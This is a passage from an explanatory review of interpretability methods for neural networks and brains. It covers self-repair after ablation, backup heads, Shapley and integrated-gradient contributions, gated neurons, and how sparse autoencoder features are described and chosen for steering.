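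Removing a unit that scores zero can still damage the network. For example, removing h1 from the four-unit network in the second section harms yA, even though h2 carries the same information. Gutknecht and colleagues make the same point about trained networks, whose fixed weights may be unable to use the remaining information. Their measure therefore gives only a lower bound on the damage.

Gutknecht and colleagues also trained networks with a form of dropout that silenced one random unit in a chosen layer at every step, which encouraged the units to duplicate one another's information. The layer's average on the measure fell about a hundredfold. Removing a unit then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 per cent on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9 per cent in the ordinary networks. The remaining units held the necessary information, and the later layers could use it.

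The measure may be less useful in wide layers. In a network that compressed and reconstructed photographs of faces, with up to 2,048 units in a layer, the measure's average was practically zero throughout. Almost nothing depended on any single unit, so the measure gives little basis for ranking the units.

### Direct and indirect effects

Other units in the same layer are not the only ones that can make up for a loss. Self-repair is a change in later parts of a network that offsets an ablation during the same computation, without retraining. To detect it, researchers have to separate what a component does to the output itself from what it does through later components. Let h be its activation, c the replacement, m(h) the outputs of the later components when the activation is h, and g(h, m) the final output. Then

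total effect = g(h, m(h)) − g(c, m(c))

direct effect = g(h, m(h)) − g(c, m(h))

indirect effect = g(h, m(h)) − g(h, m(c))

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the researcher replaces the component's activation but holds all later components at their original outputs. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher keeps the component's original activation but gives later components the outputs they would have had after the ablation. If the output is a simple sum, the total effect equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect. Self-repair then appears as an indirect effect with the opposite sign to the direct effect.

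Direct effects are easy to estimate in a transformer. Each attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the model converts the final total into a score for every possible next word. A component's direct effect on a word's score is approximately what its output contributes in this conversion.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of measurement in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". It replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP block at a time with the same component's output on other prompts, and recorded the score of the word that the intact model had rated highest.

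For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. In the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the compensation.

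At least two wiring patterns can produce such results. In a backup, a later component contributes only when the first one doesn't. In erasure, a later component normally cancels some of what the first one adds, and stops when there is nothing to cancel. In each row of this table, the first component adds 10 to the output, so its direct effect is 10.

| Wiring | Later component before ablation | Output before | Later component after ablation | Output after | Total effect |
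|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Full erasure | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 per cent erasure | −7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With erasure, the first component's net contribution was already smaller than its direct effect before the ablation, and nothing replaces it afterward. McGrath and colleagues found evidence of both patterns. Attention layers accounted for more of the compensation after ablations early in the model, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP blocks erasing less.

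### Self-repair after removing single heads

Because replacing a whole layer is a drastic change, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced single attention heads. They also used ordinary text from the models' training data instead of a narrow set of prompts. They still found self-repair in many later layers across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

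Part of the repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the model calculates its scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, which raises the scores of words it already favoured. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, the change in a word's score is

change = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution

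Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which is less than half the 0.5 we would expect to lose, even though no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that normalisation makes up for 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average.

Erasure by individual neurons accounted for much of the rest of the repair. In over 40 per cent of the cases studied in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP block made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect. These neurons differed between prompts. For a head in a smaller model, Rushing and Nanda found no neuron that was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 per cent of the words.

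They argue that self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it first appears, because a few components matter far more than the rest and should still stand out even if self-repair makes the measured damage too small. Components of moderate importance are more likely to be missed.

### Finding backups

A backup that contributes nothing until another component fails is especially hard to find. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant unit in the intact network. Both can have the same activation, the same derivative of the output and the same single-ablation effect of zero. To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove the main component first.

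Gong and colleagues tested this on the circuit in GPT-2 small that chooses between two names. Three heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output, and Wang and colleagues had identified eight others as backups. Removing the three name movers reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response partly explains why the first loss was small. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

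Their method scores each remaining head by how much its ablation effect grows after the name movers are removed. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The number of tests grows only linearly with the number of heads, but the researcher must already know which components to remove first. In a wider test on several kinds of heads, the score correlated only weakly with the measured repair (average rank correlation 0.12).

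Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, found that not all of the eight heads behave like backups. Three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed, as expected of a backup. The two studies used different replacement values, which may explain some of the disagreement.

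Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found a large interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model. Replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads reduced the right name's lead by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads in the model reduced it by only 3.68. Replacing the outputs of the other heads lowered the lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's outputs had already been replaced. Because the effect of these heads depended on the circuit, no single number could describe their importance. Ruling out every such interaction would require testing combinations of components, which is impractical in a large model.

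### A trained function or a by-product

Self-repair is puzzling because nobody removes components from a language model in normal use, so a spare component would seem to waste capacity. Training with dropout makes networks robust to missing units, as the experiment by Gutknecht and colleagues shows, and may explain some self-repair, but it isn't necessary, because the model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without it. They speculate that training might sometimes break a component by accident and so favor networks that still work without it, but did not test this.

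Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream holds a draft of the answer and that many layers act to reduce its remaining error. Several heads might then be able to do the same job, with later ones doing it only if earlier ones haven't. In support of this, the backup heads in GPT-2 small also copy names in other kinds of text, and they start doing so in the two-name task when researchers give them the input that the name movers normally receive. On this account, the backups learned to copy names during training, but their response to an ablation is a side effect. The hypothesis doesn't fit every component, since the network doesn't seem to compensate when researchers ablate heads that continue repeated sequences.

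The most direct evidence for a by-product comes from Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that were responsible for just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from 1 (the original value) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer). A backup that switches on after a failure should show no response until the signal has become weak enough. A component that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength should follow a straight line:

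contribution = own + γλ

If own is 0.1 and γ is −0.5, the component lowers the score of the right answer by 0.4 when λ is 1 and raises it by 0.1 when λ is 0. The component follows the same rule in both cases, but someone who compared only these two might think that the ablation had switched on a helper.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small's two-name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in the true-or-false task, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough average.

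These results show that much apparent repair can occur without any mechanism for detecting damage. They don't explain why training produced components that oppose the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity, so the proportion that opposed the signal may not be typical.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the opposition. They studied the two-name task in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead rose above its final value in the middle layers and then fell, partly because later heads suppressed it. In the two largest, the lead was highest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suggest that small models use suppression to correct an exaggerated intermediate answer. If so, suppression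 is useful in normal operation, and its weakening after an ablation is a side effect.

The amount of repair also depended on model size. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together contributed 0.5 to the lead, the 410-million-parameter model made up for the whole loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38. Suppression had been reducing the lead by about 1.1 in the smaller model but only 0.2 in the larger one, so the larger model had less suppression to release. Its weaker repair is hard to explain if training built self-repair as protection against damage. Release of suppression was only part of the explanation, however. Even in the largest model, some other heads responded to the loss, and the lead fell further when Gupta and colleagues prevented them from doing so.

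## Activity compared with causal contribution in recurrent and image networks

When neuroscientists can decode information from a brain region that an animal seems able to do without, they also find it hard to tell whether the region is unused or whether other regions make up for its loss.

### Decodable information in the brain

Tremblay, Testard and colleagues (2022), in *Non-necessary neural activity in the primate cortex*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys during four cognitive tasks. Earlier studies had found that lesions of the recorded area impaired only one of these tasks. Tuning was equally common and strong in all four, both in single neurons and in groups of neurons, so tuning did not indicate which task required the area.

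Tuning is therefore a poor guide to which tasks depend on an area. Healthy monkeys may still use the signals, however, because other areas may take over after a lesion. For example, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) reports that the brain compensated for the deficits from inactivation at two timescales.

Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, added activity instead of removing it. The fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, responds selectively to faces, but such regions often also contain decodable information about other things. Schalk and colleagues tested whether that extra information affects what a person sees. Their patient was a 26-year-old man with epilepsy whose doctors had placed strips of electrodes over this part of his brain to find the source of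 his seizures. Several neighbouring electrodes recorded strong responses to faces, and a nearby site responded most to colour.

The researchers then stimulated one site at a time while the patient looked at various objects. Stimulating the face area made him see an illusory face, whatever the object was. When he looked at a box, he briefly saw two eyes and a mouth. Stimulating the colour sites made him see illusory rainbows. The box or ball did not change in appearance, although we might have expected it to if the face area's information about such objects helped him to see them.

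This evidence comes from a single patient, whose descriptions were hesitant. Discover's *Facephenes* points out that the transcript doesn't make clear whether the faces seemed to be part of the objects or on top of them. Electrical stimulation also affects many cells at once, so it could trigger the region's usual response to faces without disturbing a finer pattern of activity that helps people see boxes.

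### Contribution at each moment

Neither study could measure the activity and the effect of every cell. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) cite both studies in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* and compare activity with effect in artificial networks, where they could remove units in many combinations.

They used the Shapley value, the average difference a unit makes when researchers restore the units in random order. The score in such calculations is usually a single number, such as accuracy. Fakhar and colleagues used the output signal itself, which gives each unit a contribution at every time step:

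γᵢ(t) = average over orders of [y(t) with the units restored before i, plus i − y(t) with only the units restored before i]

Here y(t) is the output at time t, which is the sum of all the units' contributions at that step. A unit in a network that runs for 500 steps has 500 contributions, which researchers can plot beside its 500 activations.

Fakhar and colleagues first tried the method on one artificial neuron with 30 sine waves as its inputs, one for each combination of five amplitudes and six frequencies. When the neuron added the waves, each wave's contribution was the wave itself. When the neuron doubled the sum, each contribution was twice as large as the wave but still perfectly correlated with it.

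In the third case, the neuron passed the sum through the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, a nonlinear function that squeezes any number to between −1 and 1. The contributions no longer had the same shape as the waves. They also differed from what we would get by passing each wave through tanh separately, because the squeezing depends on the total. For example, a neuron might have only two inputs, a and b, with a always equal to 1.

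| b | Output, tanh(a + b) | Rise when a returns first | Rise when a returns second | Contribution of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

The contribution of a falls by half as b increases, although a never changes. Recording only a would not reveal this.

### A recurrent network with 36 units

The main experiment used an echo state network, a recurrent network whose hidden units have fixed, random connections. Training sets only the readout weights, which combine the hidden units' activations into the output. The network had 36 hidden units and learned to continue a chaotic series of numbers. It received the true series as feedback during training, and afterwards received its own output instead.

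Fakhar and colleagues found that a unit's activity differed from its contribution, as they had expected, but was not the good indicator of it that they had also expected. Some units' contributions correlated positively with their activity, some negatively, and some not at all. The units they chose to illustrate these three cases had very similar activity but quite different contributions. Unit 32 made a considerable contribution even though it was nearly silent, with activations between −0.0003 and 0.007.

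Some of this gap comes from the readout weights. Apart from a term for the network's constant input, the output is a weighted sum of the activations:

y(t) = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + w₃₆x₃₆(t)

If a unit's contribution were defined simply as its weight times its activation, wᵢxᵢ(t), it could be computed without ablations. The correlation between this contribution and the unit's activity would be exactly 1 if the weight was positive and −1 if it was negative. A large weight could also give a nearly silent unit like unit 32 a large effect, as it did for unit h5 in the second section.

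The weights affected the size of the contributions that Fakhar and colleagues measured. The unit with the largest absolute weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, while the unit with the smallest did the reverse. The same pattern appeared in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. But a fixed weight can only scale a signal or flip its sign, so it cannot explain why some units' contributions were uncorrelated with their activity.

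Fakhar and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to changes in how the remaining units interact after an ablation. Removing a unit from a recurrent network changes the activity of the others, both directly and through the output, which feeds back into the network. In a chaotic system, even small differences tend to grow.

The resulting contributions can be hard to interpret. Suppose the intact network produces the wave sin t, and removing a unit delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle without changing its height. The difference between the two outputs is a wave about 1.41 times as high as the original. The method attributes all of this difference to the removed unit, even at moments when the unit was barely active.

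The contributions also depend on retraining. Fakhar and colleagues retrained the readout after each ablation to keep the damaged networks stable, so the remaining units could partly compensate for the missing ones. An ordinary ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Fakhar and colleagues say retraining did not affect the overall pattern, citing their repetitions with different seeds, but retraining could have affected every repetition in the same way.

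The near-zero correlations therefore show that a unit's current activity is a poor guide to how the output would differ if the network had run without that unit. The readout still received exactly that activity, multiplied by a weight.

### Weights, pixels and computing time

The size of a unit's weights, like its activity, can be a poor guide to its contribution. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) compared each unit's Shapley value with the average size of its incoming and outgoing weights, using networks with one hidden layer trained to recognise handwritten digits. In networks with up to 50 hidden units, there was almost no correlation unless training included a penalty on large weights. The correlation was higher in larger networks, and it was high at every size with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Such a penalty shrinks weights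 that do little to reduce the loss, so the weights that stay large are more likely to matter.

The penalty also made accuracy depend on fewer units. Removing the 40 most important of 200 units reduced accuracy to chance in networks trained with the penalty, but only to about 50 per cent in networks trained without it.

Dixit and colleagues also calculated contributions to every pixel of an image from a network that generates pictures of faces. The network has 1,987 filters, each producing one feature map. Filters in the first layer contributed to large facial features, while filters in later layers contributed to edges and textures. Image classifiers usually have the opposite order, with early layers responding to edges and later ones to objects. The three filters in the last layer of the face network supplied the red, green and blue of the final image.

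When the researchers removed a group of filters that contributed to teeth, the network generated a smile with closed lips rather than leaving a gap in the face. Removing the groups for both eyes and teeth also closed the lips, but left a strange dark shape around the eyes. So knowing what a group of filters contributes to doesn't always tell us what the network will produce without it. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies what each unit does, but not how.

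The method's other limitation is the computing time it needs. Dixit and colleagues applied it to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 subnetworks called experts, eight in each of its 32 layers. Even with only 1,000 random orders, the calculation took nearly nine days on one processor. It revealed a large imbalance in the first layer, where removing one expert lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent but removing the other seven made little difference.

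### Contributions from derivatives

A cheaper approach estimates contributions from derivatives, without removing anything. Melander and colleagues do this in a method called CODEC, short for contribution decomposition. The simplest version multiplies a unit's activation by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

contribution = h × ∂y/∂h

Like the score that Singh and Krishna used to choose neurons, it combines upstream and downstream information. However, this formula uses the derivative only at the unit's current activation, and so it can miss a large effect that has levelled off. Integrated gradients avoid the problem by following the network as its input changes gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real input:

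contribution = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h) × (dh/dα) dα

Here α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input. In practice, researchers divide the path into steps, multiply the change in h at each step by the derivative there, and add up the results. Melander and colleagues used ten steps.

Suppose a network has an input x, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = 4x and h2 = x

y = 5 × min(h1, 1) − 2 × h2

The term min(h1, 1) is the smaller of h1 and 1, so raising h1 above 1 has no further effect. If the baseline is x = 0 and the real input is x = 1, the output rises from 0 to 3.

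| Unit | Activation | Derivative at x = 1 | Activation × derivative | Integrated gradients | Change in y when set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| h2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Total | | | −2 | 3 | |

The derivative for h1 is 5 until h1 reaches 1, and 0 after that. Integrated gradients include the first part of the path, so they give h1 a contribution of 5, which matches the damage from removing it. The simpler formula gives h1 a contribution of 0. The integrated gradients of all the units in a layer like this one also always add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input.

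Integrated gradients don't always match the effect of an ablation. Suppose that y = min(h1 + h2, 1) and both units rise together from 0 to 1. The output stops rising when each unit reaches 0.5, so integrated gradients assign each a contribution of 0.5. But removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1. Like the Shapley value, integrated gradients therefore don't reveal redundancy.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) had earlier proposed the same measure under the name conductance in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, but found it slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) then proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients calculated at the hidden layer, which standard software can compute efficiently.

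Dhamdhere and colleagues tested how well several measures agree with ablation in an image classifier. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters that ranked highest on each measure, removed them one at a time, and recorded how far the score of the predicted label fell. The drop had a correlation of 0.07 with activation, 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with activation times derivative. They caution that the test favours activation times derivative, because removing one filter is much like taking a derivative with a large step. Even so, among the most active filters, activation was a poor predictor of how far the score fell.

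### Contributions in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues applied integrated gradients to ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They calculated each channel's contribution to the score of the network's top-rated label and summed it over all positions in the image.

In every layer they examined, a few channels accounted for more of the total contribution than of the total activation. The researchers measured this with the Hoyer index, which for n channels with values c is

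sparsity = (√n − Σ|c| / √Σc²) / (√n − 1)

The index is 0 if all the values are the same size and 1 if only one is nonzero. For example, if four channels each have an activation of 3, the sparsity of their activations is 0. If their contributions are 4, 3, 0 and 0, the sparsity of the contributions is (2 − 7/5)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. The contributions in ResNet-50 became sparser in deeper layers. Many channels that are active on a photograph therefore contribute little to its label.

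The contributions also showed negative effects that activations do not. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions at some positions tended to have large negative ones at others. This relationship weakened with depth, and deeper channels tended to push the score mostly in one direction. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels respond to edges and textures, which are similar at neighbouring positions, and that the opposing contributions help to remove this repetition, but they did not test this. An early channel's total contribution can be misleading because opposing contributions cancel. For example, contributions of 10 at one position and −9 at another add up to 1, although the channel had large effects at both.

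Melander and colleagues tested whether contributions identify the channels that matter for a class. To choose groups of channels, they trained two sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild their input from a small number of recurring patterns. They trained one on contributions and the other on activations, and the two rebuilt their data about equally well. For each of the 1,000 classes, they found the pattern most correlated with the class, then either removed its most heavily weighted channels or kept only those.

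Removing 2 per cent of the channels, chosen by contribution, greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and had little effect on other classes. With only those channels kept, the network could recognise that class but not others. Across classes, the researchers could destroy recognition by removing fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than when they chose them by activation. The ablations became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

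Like Singh and Krishna's score, contributions could be expected to have some advantage, because they already include an estimate of the effects that the test measures. The patterns also used only positive contributions, which favours channels that raise the predicted label's score. Still, the comparison shows that choosing channels by activation includes many that respond to a class without helping the network recognise it.

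### Weaker results in a vision transformer

Melander and colleagues repeated the analysis on ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. Contributions were again sparser than activations, and ablations again worked better when targets were chosen by contribution rather than activation. But the ablations were less effective overall than in ResNet-50.

One reason is the residual stream, which carries information past each block. Removing a whole MLP or attention layer from one block lowered performance by only about 10 per cent, so removing part of a layer could hardly lower it more. The method may also suit transformers less well. Melander and colleagues summed contributions over all image patches, as they had over positions in ResNet-50, and they doubt that this is the best way to break down a transformer's computation.

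In the deeper half of the model, removing the residual stream components most active for a class did more harm to other classes than to that class, even though these activations became more correlated with the classes as depth increased. Melander and colleagues suggest that some components carry information about a class while lowering its score, much as inhibitory neurons can respond to a feature and suppress it. Each layer's result came from only six trials, each with ten classes and ten images per class, so the estimates are fairly rough.

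### Choosing the output, the method and the baseline

A unit's contribution depends on which output the researcher measures. Suppose one unit adds 2 to both the "cat" score and the "dog" score in an image network. Its contribution to the "cat" score is 2, but its contribution to the difference between the two scores is 0, so it doesn't affect which one is higher.

Melander and colleagues tried several outputs, including the highest score, the difference between the two highest scores, and the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the network is. A positive contribution to entropy means that a unit makes the network less certain, so the sign means something quite different than it does for the scores. Contributions to the highest score and to the difference between the top two were about equally sparse in every layer. This suggests that sparsity depends little on which of these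 two outputs is used, but the largest contributions could still come from different channels.

The two formulas above also gave similar sparsity. They give identical contributions in a linear network with a baseline of zero, but differ when the derivative changes along the path from the baseline. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients took 293 milliseconds per image, about three times as long as the 93 milliseconds for a version of activation times derivative.

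The baseline matters for the same reason the replacement value matters in an ablation. If a unit's activation stays at 5 along the whole path from the black image to the real one, integrated gradients give it a contribution of 0, just as mean-ablating a unit that never varies has no effect. Activation times derivative can give the same unit a large contribution, because it compares the activation with zero.

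## What triggers a unit and what it promotes in language models

A neuron in a language model takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to the same stream. Researchers can therefore use just its input and output weights to compare what it responds to with what it adds.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a separate residual stream, or running total, for each token. In GPT-2 small, each stream is a vector of 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model normalises this vector and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

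### Input weights and output weights

An MLP neuron of the older kind is an ordinary unit whose input weights w_in and output weights w_out each include one weight for every number in the stream:

activation = ReLU(w_in · x)

vector added to the stream = activation × w_out

Here x is the normalised stream, and w_in · x is its weighted sum, which is large when x has a large component in the direction of w_in.

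Many recent models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated neurons instead. These have another set of input weights, w_gate:

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is a smooth function like ReLU, but it dips slightly below zero when its input is weakly negative. If w_gate · x is 4 and w_in · x is 3, the activation is about 11.8. If w_in · x is −3 instead, it is about −11.8, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. The same gated neuron can therefore promote a token in one context and suppress it in another.

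Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of gated neurons in 12 models using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In every model, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

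A neuron with a positive cosine enriches a direction, adding more of what it detects. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B activates when the stream already contains a prediction of "review", such as after the description of an e-book, and strengthens that prediction. A neuron with a negative cosine depletes a direction, removing some of what it detects.

The gate often adds a condition, so a neuron might strengthen "review" only when the stream also indicates that the next word should be a verb. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons had output weights whose cosine with at least one of their two sets of input weights was above 0.5 or below -0.5. The share rose to about half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 per cent of these neurons were conditional and enriching.

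Gerstner and Schütze suggest that early neurons add related information, such as "Dublin" when the residual stream contains "Ireland", and that late neurons remove information that is not needed to predict the next token. They did not test this by ablation. The pattern seems to depend on the type of neuron, because an earlier study of GPT-2, which has no gates, found depleting neurons mostly in the earlier layers.

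An individual neuron's weights can also be misleading. Judging by its weights, one late neuron in OLMo-7B appears to deplete "again". But when "again" is only weakly present in the residual stream, the gate's input is slightly negative, Swish outputs a small negative number, and the neuron strengthens "again" instead. Gate and input weights can also detect the same concept even when they are at right angles. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, yet each has a cosine of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with these as its gate and input weights activates positively only when both entries of x are positive, so it detects (1, 1) more precisely than either set of weights could alone.

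### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Comparing weights does not produce a readable label for a neuron, and many neurons have no single label that fits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, notes that single neurons in both artificial and biological networks seem to respond to several kinds of input. Many researchers therefore study directions in the residual stream instead.

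They often find these directions with sparse autoencoders, the pattern-finding networks that Melander and colleagues also used to group channels. A sparse autoencoder turns a stream vector x into a longer list of activations a, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ keeps the activations from being negative and helps make most of them zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one feature. The feature's row in W_enc determines which streams activate it, and its column in W_dec is the direction it represents. A feature therefore has an upstream and a downstream side, much as a neuron does. However, the model runs without the autoencoder, so to measure a feature's effect, researchers have to change its activation and put the altered vector back into the model.

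### Describing a feature by its triggers or its output

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what those texts have in common. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared this method with two based on the feature's effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and lists the tokens whose scores it raises or lowers most. This takes a single matrix multiplication but leaves out the effects of later layers. The second amplifies the feature while the model processes random texts and lists the tokens whose scores change most.

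What activates a unit can be quite different from what it promotes. One feature activated on sentences about competition in business and finance but promoted words related to war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which we couldn't infer from either fact alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues put each description through two tests:

- In the trigger test, a language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher mean activation.
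- In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature and two random ones while the model continued some open-ended prompts. Another language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better than output-based ones on the trigger test but worse on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, they passed the trigger test 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 and 74.0 per cent for the two output-based methods. For residual stream features in Gemma-2 2B, they passed the output test 49.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 and 54.9 per cent for the output-based methods. None of these methods did very well on the output test, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy.

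Using the promoted tokens as evidence alongside the activating texts helped even with predicting what triggers a feature. For the same Gemma-2 features, it raised the pass rate on the trigger test from about 57 to 67 per cent.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features. The descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of the features and had no clear relation for 13 per cent. For 23 per cent, the promoted tokens expressed a broader version of the concept in the activating texts, and for another 23 per cent, the two descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement may well be lower among features in general.

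A unit's output can also help researchers find its triggers. Some features seem "dead" only because the dataset contains no text that activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 seemingly dead features from Gemma-2 and wrote prompts using the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. Of the residual stream features, 62 per cent activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9.1 per cent of those in the MLP layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough.

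### Choosing features for steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it generates text, to push the text towards a concept. It is the opposite of an ablation. Radford and colleagues steered a model when they fixed the sentiment neuron at a chosen value. To steer with a feature, researchers amplify its activation, so they first have to choose a feature.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each feature an input score and an output score. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature's direction promotes most through the unembedding. The input score is the proportion of the feature's most activating tokens that are also in this list. For the output score, the researchers amplified the feature while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list:

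P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

output score = P after amplification − P before

The output score is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes one of its tokens almost certain.

In two sizes of Gemma-2, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, which suggests they do intermediate processing that neither input nor output tokens describe well. Few features scored high on both.

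Two examples show why the difference between input and output scores matters for steering. A feature in layer 8 activates on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature gives later layers information about the current word but does not make the model write that word. A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

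Choosing features by output score made steering more successful. Across all layers, the generated texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens promoted by the steered feature. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised this average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. Part of the gain comes from favouring late layers, but the score also helped within those layers. The test favours the output score because the test and the score both count the same promoted tokens.

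AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the steered texts, provides a more independent test. An earlier study reported scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for sparse autoencoder features from two layers of Gemma-2 9B. Arad and colleagues removed features with output scores below 0.1 and obtained 0.546 and 0.470, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement. But their own experiment without filtering gave 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering raised the score by 86 per cent in one layer and 21 per cent in the other. Asking the model to write about the concept scored much higher, about 1.07 for both layers.

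The later paper *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the features whose activations had the strongest statistical association with a behaviour gave worse steering than was possible, across several methods and tasks.

A feature's effect can also depend on which other features point in similar directions. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how far they had to push a feature to raise a model's rate of refusing requests by 10 percentage points. Pushing a feature by α also moves the stream by α × c along any direction whose cosine with the feature is c. For example, if α is 10 and c is 0.4, the stream moves by 4 along that direction.

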